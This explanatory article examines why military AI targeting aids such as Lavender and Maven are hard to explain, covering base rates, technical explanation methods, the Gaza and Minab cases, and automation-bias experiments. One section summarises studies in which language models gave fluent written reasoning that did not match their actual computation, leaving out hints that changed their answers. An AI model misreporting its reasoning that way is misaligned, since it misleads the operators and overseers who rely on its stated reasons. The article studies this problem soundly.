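# The explainability gap in military AI targeting and decision-support systems

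## Why can a targeting recommendation not be explained?

A military AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people recommendations, including whom or what to attack. A human still decides whether to attack. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender and the American Maven. The people who must approve a system's recommendations often cannot find out why the system made them. Researchers call this opacity. Its opposite, explainability, is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for an output in a form its user can understand and check.

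Computer aids for targeting are decades old, and most of them were easy to explain. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone with the formula can redo the calculation by hand. Newer systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, so there is no written rule to look up.

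### From sensor data to an approved strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published military doctrine into a four-phase cycle. A command sets its goals, staff identify targets and draw up lists, units carry out the attack, and analysts assess the damage. A decision-support system can help in any of these phases, though using one to set goals is probably still mostly an aspiration. It can filter and flag intelligence (description), forecast where enemy troops will move (prediction), or nominate a target or a munition to use against it (recommendation).

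An autonomous weapon system works only in the attack phase. Once someone activates it, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so a false identification can lead directly to a death. With a decision-support system, a false identification does harm only if a person acts on it. The two kinds of system can be hard to distinguish. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves every recommendation effectively turns decision support into an autonomous weapon.

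The person who decides on an attack must apply international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and other military objectives, never civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

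### One recommendation, step by step

Imagine a system that searches a city's adult population for members of an armed group. It first fuses data, combining phone records, location histories, intercepted messages and old intelligence files into one profile per person. This takes guesswork, since one man may carry two phones and a whole family may share one. The operator sees only the merged profile and can no longer tell last week's intercept from a three-year-old file. Before a force fields the system, a legal reviewer checks that its use would be lawful. But the data feeds keep changing, so the system will use different data in war than it did during the review.

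A model then learns from labelled examples. Developers supply profiles of people, some of whom analysts have marked as members of the group, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists of this kind, on which a person can appear because their daily movements and habits correlate with those of other *suspected* targets. If the labels record suspicion rather than confirmed membership, the model learns to predict whom analysts would suspect. The operator does not see who applied the labels, or whether the group's cooks and clerks counted as members. The reviewer could at least ask for the labelling rules, which are about the easiest explanation to provide because they require only a document and no new technique.

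The model gives each new person a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines hundreds of quantities into that number, and the operator cannot recover them from it. The score also looks like a probability but may not be one. It means "87 in 100 such people are fighters" only if someone has compared the scores with verified cases from a similar population, a check that statisticians call calibration. An operator looking at a screen usually cannot tell whether the developers did this, though a reviewer can find out.

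Someone also has to decide how many mistakes to accept by setting a threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list. A commander who wants more targets can lower it. An operator who sees only the names on the list does not know what the threshold is or whether it has recently changed. If it changes after a reviewer approves the system, the system is running at a threshold the reviewer has not examined.

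The operator sees a name or a point on a map. Some of the information behind it is left out deliberately. Blanchard and Bruun point out that these systems exist to give a reduced picture of the battlefield, and an analyst who went back through all the underlying material to recover the reasons would lose the speed. A later investigation depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and human steps led to an output. The profile as it stood that day can't be reconstructed unless someone logged it.

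The operator lacks the grounds for a single nomination, while the reviewer lacks an account of how the system behaves over thousands of them. Zhou and Danks, in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue more generally that different people need different types of intelligibility for different purposes.

### What a score leaves out

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A targeting tool flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 other people, so about one flagged person in four is not a fighter. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 98.7% of adults correctly.

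The reason is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. Call that share *p*, the share of fighters that the tool flags *s*, and the share of other people that it flags *f*. Then the share of flagged people who really are fighters is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and with *p* = 0.03, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01 it comes to 0.74. Small changes in the inputs move the result a long way. All the figures below are invented too.

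| Situation | Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Flagged people who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30,000 | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 26% |
| Same tool, fewer fighters | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,900 (1%) | 52% |
| Lower threshold | 30,000 | 28,500 (95%) | 29,100 (3%) | 51% |
| Higher threshold | 30,000 | 21,000 (70%) | 1,940 (0.2%) | 8% |

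If the fighters leave the city and the civilians stay, the tool performs much worse, even though its code hasn't changed and nothing looks different on the operator's screen.

An operator may not know how often a system is wrong or which of its recommendations are wrong, and these two gaps call for different remedies. Testing and disclosure can address the first: a force that checked a sample of flagged people could print "one in four of these is wrong" at the top of the list without explaining a single score. Identifying the wrong recommendations is harder, and the operator needs reasons to do it. This need is pressing because Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, tells attackers to presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian (Wood, 2024, *Explainable AI in the military domain*). An operator can hardly apply that presumption without knowing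 which cases are doubtful.

### Four sources of opacity

At least four separate problems can prevent an operator from learning the reasons for a targeting recommendation. Only one of them comes from machine learning itself, though people often group them all under the term "black box".

The learned model itself can make a targeting recommendation impossible to explain. A deep neural network computes its output through many layers of numbers, and the patterns it learns in training need not match any concept that humans have a word for. An engineer can print out all of those numbers and still be unable to give a reason for the recommendation. Wood distinguishes practical limits from real barriers to understanding the network's processing. Practical limits arise when a system has too many interacting parts for a person to work through, even though someone could in principle. An operator with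 a few minutes to decide can't get an explanation in either case.

A recommendation is also harder to explain when it comes from a chain of models. One model may transcribe a phone call, another translate it, and a third match the names in it to people before a final model gives the score. Each model runs on the previous one's output as if it were correct. If a chain had five models, each right 95% of the time and erring independently (invented figures again), all five would be right in only 77% of cases. Even a perfect explanation of the last model would give "called a known commander" as a reason without showing that the name came from a bad transcription. Blanchard and Bruun expect this kind of difficulty to grow when staff rely on AI outputs early in the targeting cycle, because later decisions then rest on analyses that are hard to trace to their source. A chain of hand-written programs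 or human clerks can have the same fault.

Even a simple, readable rule is unreliable when the age or origin of its data is unknown. For example, "Strike the building if the file lists it as a barracks" fails when the file is out of date. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that systems may not perform in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The report is about autonomous systems, but decision-support systems have the same data problem. As Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates, soldiers can watch for an error that testing revealed, such as a camera that mistakes trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people, and no test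 ever produced that error, they have no reason to doubt the reading until after the shooting.

Secrecy is another reason a recommendation may go unexplained. Governments classify a system's data and performance figures, and often its existence, and a vendor may treat the model's design as a trade secret. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from a Canadian think tank, Marijan (2025) distinguishes internal transparency, meaning what a force's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. Armed forces are more willing to offer the internal kind. Marijan accepts that they have a real reason to withhold details of how a system works, because an enemy could learn from them how to feed it corrupted data. Research on neural networks cannot remove this secrecy, but a government can lift it fully or partly, for a cleared reviewer if not for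 the public.

### What the technical remedies give

Military funding, above all from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, has driven much of the growth of explainable AI, the field that tries to make model outputs intelligible. Most of its methods address the learned model, not the chain, the data or the secrecy around it.

The most direct remedy is to use a model that people can read. A short decision tree is a list of yes-or-no questions. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an analyst can see how much each input contributed. In both cases, the computation itself is the explanation. Such models can do well on tables of named quantities, such as the number of calls or nights spent at an address, but they perform poorly on raw video or speech, where deep networks are mostly used.

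When nobody can read a network, developers turn to post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterward. One such method, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the credit for the score, for example by changing or deleting inputs one at a time and recording how much the score changes. The operator might then learn that contact with a certain phone number raised a score by 0.30 and a recent change of address raised it by 0.12. Someone can then check the phone number. But the attribution does not show that the number belongs to a fighter, or that moving house has anything to do with fighting, since nearly everyone moves in a city under bombardment. And when two inputs usually occur together, the method may divide the credit between them more or less arbitrarily.

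Developers can also train a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates the opaque one, and study the surrogate instead. Marijan stresses that a surrogate is an approximation and may capture only a snapshot of what happens inside the original. Some scholars Marijan cites call the result "ersatz understanding". Surrogates are also most likely to mislead in unusual cases, where an operator most needs help.

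Example-based explanation shows the operator the training cases most similar to the person being assessed, or the smallest change that would have put the person's score below the threshold. It suits people who are used to reasoning from precedent. If the three most similar "fighters" are all taxi drivers with many contacts, the operator may spot the problem at once. But the model's own measure determines which cases count as similar, and the labels on those cases may also be wrong.

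A language model can also write out its reasons in ordinary prose. This is the most readable form of explanation, but its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the model's actual computation, is the easiest to overrate. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested faithfulness by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In the rest, it gave other grounds for the answer.

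In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their technique gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

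Newer models have since replaced all three, and multiple-choice questions and sums are very different from intelligence files, so these figures should not be applied to any targeting tool. They do show that a model can give fluent reasons that do not match the computation behind its answer. The gap could be wider in a targeting system, because the language model that writes the justification may not be the model that produced the score. Its text would then be a plausible reading of the profile by a system that had no part in the decision.

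A partial explanation could still be useful to an operator. In *From Black Box to Watchtower*, Marwala discusses software that forecasts conflicts, and compares a bare "70% likely" with an output that also explains why, where the evidence is weakest and which assumptions drive the result. Much of that information is about the evidence rather than the network, so a system using any kind of model could already display the age and source of each item in a profile.

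### Predictable without being understandable

There is a serious argument that operators do not need explanations as long as they know when the system works. It starts from the distinction between predictability and understandability, which is central to *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 UNIDIR study by Arthur Holland Michel. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release for the study, said that nobody had made clear what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system. The study's summary in UNIDIR (2023), a catalogue of the institute's work, links predictability to a system doing what people expect and understandability to its doing so for intelligible reasons.

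A system can be predictable without being understandable, and vice versa. A network that has correctly identified one type of tank in ten thousand varied trials is predictable in those conditions, even if no one can say what it responds to in the image. A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand, but no one can predict who will step on it.

Wood builds on this to argue that users need predictability. A soldier who knows when a weapon will and will not work can use it responsibly without being able to explain it, much as a handler can work with a dog without knowing how it thinks. On this view, explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or look for the cause of a new fault. Wood adds that explanations may even do harm in the field by making a system seem safer to rely on than it is.

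Wood's argument is strong for the weapons it starts from, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions. A missile can detect whether a radar is transmitting, and range tests can measure how often it finds the radar. The argument is weaker for software that nominates people. Sensors cannot detect whether someone belongs to an armed group, and after a strike nobody may establish whether the person killed was a fighter. Without verified outcomes, no one can measure the error rate or show that the system is predictable in Wood's sense. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to keep false positives low, even though this means missing more real targets. In the invented city, that setting is the bottom row of the table, where 8% of the flagged people are not fighters. A commander under pressure to find more targets could choose the row above it.

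## What do the reported cases in Gaza and Iran show?

An Israeli intelligence officer says that in Gaza, when no one was left whose score was high enough to justify a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold" because superiors kept shouting for more targets. *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published in April 2024, calls this officer B. and also draws on five others. All six spoke anonymously, had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

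### What the officers described

In their account, Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It learned from the profiles of known members. A second program, the Gospel, proposes buildings to target. The Conversation, summarising an earlier +972 report, uses its Hebrew name, Habsora, and says it generates targets "almost automatically". A third, Where's Daddy?, tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home, so that the air force can bomb him there.

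In earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers built a case against each one by hand. After 7 October it allowed such strikes on every member of Hamas's military wing. Israel hadn't routinely tracked the junior members, so it turned to software to find them. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when the army approved automatic use of its lists. After that, officers had to treat a marking more or less as an order. They did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking that it was a man, often by the voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a female target meant an error. But this check could not catch a man whom Lavender had marked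 wrongly. B. said most of the errors were of this kind, and arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

Officers also relied on an automatic estimate of how many civilians were in a house. The software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly fled. A house of ten in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people. To save time, the army did not watch the house to check the estimate. One officer recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were hiding in it. According to two of the officers, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks of the war.

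Some of this testimony comes from officers who approve of the practices they describe and so have little reason to invent them. One officer argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior fighter and must accept the errors. B. trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Abraham says in *+972 and Local Call*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that some sources are whistleblowers and others talk openly because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified.

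But the officers disagree about timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended around the time the army approved the automatic lists. Another said the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list only some weeks into the war. The number of people marked is therefore not a reliable measure of how many were attacked.

### What the 10% error rate leaves open

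The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on a check the army made before it approved automatic use. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that about 90% had been marked correctly. Because the sample contained only marked people, the 10% is the share of marked people who should not have been on the list. An operator needs this figure, as the base-rate example showed. Applied to 37,000 people, it implies about 3,700 mistakes.

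The sample size adds only moderate uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people out of 37,000.

The definition of an error matters more. Abraham describes 90% accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas" in one passage, but says in another that the remaining 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could count as a correct result under the first definition and an error under the second. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term as loosely, more than 10% of the people marked were not fighters.

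The army also changed the threshold. B. said that the total depended on where the army set it, and that 37,000 was the peak. When the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began flagging police and civil defence staff. None of the officers mentioned a second sample at those settings, and a lower threshold generally lets in more errors, so the 10% error rate may be too low for the longest version of the list.

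Abraham does not report what evidence the checkers used. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they would have repeated its mistakes about who was carrying which phone.

The army also gave up its main way of correcting the figure later. In previous wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and who had died with him. The officers said the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time, and often did not know whether it had killed the man it was aiming at. The estimate of 3,700 does not include the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on men Lavender had marked correctly.

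### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said Lavender is "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups, and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. The IDF also said it does not use AI to identify members of armed groups or to predict who belongs to one.

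The IDF says that analysts identify targets and that information systems only help them. Its directives require analysts to independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. Commanders must then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, and the IDF says it does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

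Much of this reply describes rules, while the officers describe practice. Both accounts of the examination could be true, since a directive may require an independent examination that a unit under pressure cuts to 20 seconds. But they cannot both be right about prediction, because a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction.

A senior Israeli officer's lecture supports the six on that point. Abraham obtained footage of the 2023 talk, given at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The colonel described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decision. The machine may not be Lavender, because the colonel did not name it and Israel first used it in May 2021.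 Even so, the lecture shows that the IDF had the kind of tool it denies using in its statement.

Other official remarks are more ambiguous and do not establish how much checking the analysts did. In November 2023, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the IDF acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". UPI (2024) reported on 7 April 2024 that the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani had defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

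Human Rights Watch (2024) later examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Some of the evidence was data that the military had apparently posted online by mistake. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, researchers found it in May 2024 in the source code of a public evacuation website. It seemed to come from systems that monitor people's movements and predict civilian harm from attacks in particular areas. The data fits what the officers said about automatic casualty estimates, but it does not show how anyone used Lavender.

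### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war on Iran, the United States used Palantir's Maven system, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and drafts a plan of attack that specifies the munition, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, covered in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder, drawing on earlier press coverage, reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

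The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long staff spent reviewing each target, because they can work in parallel and may have prepared targets before the war.

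One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. O'Connor gives a toll of 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media gave 182.

On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found American forces responsible for the strike. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, which relays that report, says investigators believed that officers at US Central Command had produced the strike coordinates from outdated data. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval facility, and US records still listed it as such.

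Later reports describe two chances to notice the mistake. An intelligence analyst spotted changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but the people preparing the strike never saw it because the military's systems did not share information. The Decoder attributes this to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigators' findings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* summarises a CNN report in which three sources describe a different failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The two reports could both be true, since a general warning that a file is old is different from a note about what has changed at the site.

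AI's role is much less clear. O'Connor notes that media reports citing US officials have listed over-reliance on AI as a cause, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources in March who said the early speculation about AI was wrong. By October Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These reports can be reconciled, because software that recommends a target from a wrong record is repeating a human error.

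In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed 10 civilians. Armed forces can make such mistakes without AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchecked false assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing procedures.

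EconoTimes reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision to strike the school. Even if he is right, that would not establish what the person saw on the screen or how long they looked at it.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school strike when O'Connor's analysis appeared on 26 November 2026. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). As of June, the closest Airwars had found to an official admission was a US statement that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

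### What an explanation would have changed

The Gaza officers could apparently have learned more than they did about why Lavender flagged people. They already knew its typical errors, such as flagging a man who shared a name and nickname with a militant or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The raw intelligence existed, but the army chose not to require anyone to read it. The model may also have been hard to interpret, but that made little difference if nobody had to check why it had flagged someone.

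A short list of reasons for each score might still have helped. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of features that could raise a person's score in such a system, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. An officer who saw that a score depended mostly on one phone could have asked who was carrying it. But finding the answer takes longer than 20 seconds. Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, or 37 days for a hundred analysts working ten hours a day. The army could have done the longer checks only by attacking more slowly.

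At Minab, a perfect explanation of the model could have made the target look sounder. If Maven recommended the site because the file listed a naval facility, an explanation citing that entry would have accurately described the model's computation, even though the building was a school. Traceability addresses errors in the file more directly. A record of when each entry was made and who last confirmed it, with a link to the 2019 note, would have given staff a reason to look at a recent satellite image.

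If CNN's sources are right, though, the screen already showed the age of the intelligence, and adding more information would not have been enough. The software would have had to block the target until someone re-verified it, or commanders would have had to enforce the warning. If the missing note was the main failure, the remedy is to connect the databases. Only the investigators' full findings could show which failure mattered more.

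Outsiders cannot settle the central facts about Lavender or Minab. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the reported claims about Lavender unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The public does not know what threshold applied on a given day, or how many of the 37,000 people the air force attacked. For Minab, the public does not know whether Maven found the site or took it from an older target list, or whether Maven was the program that displayed the warnings. Secrecy may also prevent a company that sells a model to the military from finding out whether the model helped select a particular target.

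## Would explanations help operators catch wrong recommendations?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or miss something because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice they should have trusted.

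Both mistakes have cost lives. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification failed. Military practice favoured the automated settings, and three people died. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

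Automation bias is harder to resist when a system doesn't explain its recommendations. An operator who sees only a name and a score has no stated reasons to test. Disagreeing takes extra time because they must build a separate case from other evidence.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. When the advice came from AI, people with the least AI background switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Knowing a little about AI may therefore make people trust it more than knowing nothing. But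 switching isn't always a mistake, and these participants had good reason to want help because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same task and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully was enough to find the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and AI background. As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

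Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was the more common fault. This finding is weaker because they count any failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection. Their 516 cadet rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (about 524), so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed the cadet's first answer.

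*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people defer to a robot in a drone simulation. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images flash past, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. They had no way to check the robot's answer, because the mark was gone and the robot gave no reasons. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task did not model real target identification.

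In an Australian experiment, by contrast, labels of the kind image-recognition software produces made no detectable difference to whether trainee officers chose to shoot or hold fire. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels, and some of those labels were wrong. A longer paper on the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple scenes in which people trust their own eyes.

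People seem to resist wrong advice when they can see the answer for themselves and to follow it when they can't. None of the experiments tested this, and their tasks differed in many other ways, so it is an inference from comparing them. If it holds, operators would tend to follow wrong recommendations from software that nominates people as targets, because they can't tell by looking at someone whether he belongs to an armed group.

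The experiments on cadets and volunteers differ from real targeting work in ways that could skew the results in either direction. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong about half the time, while a fielded tool might be right nine times in ten. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so the experiments may understate automation bias in the field. On the other hand, real staff know their subject, can ask colleagues and know that people will die. Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior American officers in *AI, trust, and the war room*, but asked them about what shapes their trust in AI rather than about particular targets.

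Experiments on individuals also leave out the effect of orders. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures requiring staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even when the operator is not biased. An officer whom the army told to treat Lavender's list as an order may have known that it contained mistakes.

### Better judgement or just more approval

An explanation can make an operator approve more recommendations without helping them spot the wrong ones. Suppose 26 of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the invented city. An operator who approves 70% of both right and wrong recommendations lets about 18 wrong ones through. If a persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90%, about 23 get through. The explanation reduces errors only if it helps the operator tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the operator then approves 90% of the right recommendations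 and 50% of the wrong ones, 13 wrong ones get through.

Earlier experiments with civilians gave mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises several. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that a more interpretable model can make people overconfident. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations helped when they showed where and why the AI might fail. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without weighing its content. In a neuroradiology study it cites, fluent explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

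In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants first used AI advice alone and then with an added form of support. Written and visual explanations did not significantly improve how well they told good advice from bad. Participants who had to answer questions from the AI did improve significantly, following more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones.

The largest military study seems more encouraging. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*,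 adds that explainable features led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

Closing the gap between trust in software and trust in officers is an improvement only if the software deserves as much trust as the officers. If it doesn't, the extra detail leads people to approve more bad strikes. People may also trust officers too much, so trusting software less than an officer doesn't mean they check it enough. The result weakens the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but it doesn't establish that explanations help them catch errors, because willingness to approve a strike is different from accuracy in judging it.

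### Whether tested reliability is enough

Sceptics of explanation, such as Wood, argue that knowing when a system works is enough, as it is for a dog handler. Commanders also rely on people whose reasoning they can't explain.

In *I, Black Box*, an essay for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Kovite (2019) cites evidence that people are poor at identifying the reasons for their own choices. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They gave many reasons for choosing it, but none mentioned the word pair. Contrary to the sceptics, Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross, concludes that software that can explain itself would be an improvement on people.

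Wood has practical doubts about explanations in combat. He borrows an example in which an image classifier produced heatmaps for a photo of a dog, showing which areas of the photo influenced its output. The heatmap offered as evidence that the photo showed a Siberian husky was almost the same as the one offered as evidence that it showed a flute. A short explanation may also leave out the factor that misled the system, and a full one may take too long to read in combat.

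Kovite writes about algorithms in lethal decisions generally and, like Wood, does not start from software that lists people for an officer to approve. The comparison with animals works less well for that software. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, and uses them to judge when to put him on the leash. Wood offers this as proof that familiarity is worth more than explanation. It also shows that a handler has a cue to what the dog is after on a particular occasion and learns within moments whether the guess was right. An analyst looking at a score of 0.87 has no such cue, because the number looks the same whether it belongs to a militant or to the brother who now carries his phone. The analyst also may never learn which person was killed.

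Reliability figures also apply only to conditions like those in the test. Wood accepts that training cannot cover every situation in which a system will be used. War changes conditions quickly. People flee, swap phones and crowd into relatives' homes, all of which alters the data the software uses. A force can keep its figures current only if it continues to check who its targets were, which the Israeli army reportedly did not do for junior targets.

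Even an accurate, current error rate is an average. It helps a commander decide whether to use the tool and how much checking to require, but it can't replace evidence about the individual case.

A persuasive but false explanation can be worse than none, because it can stop an operator from pursuing a doubt. An operator who sees only a score at least knows they haven't been given a reason. In Kovite's account of the 2015 American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person directing them from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This answer assumed they were looking at the right building, but that was in doubt. A language model can write the same kind of answer, and its stated reasons may not match its computation. The safest explanations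 name something the operator can check outside the system, such as a dated photograph or an original intercept.

### What else could help

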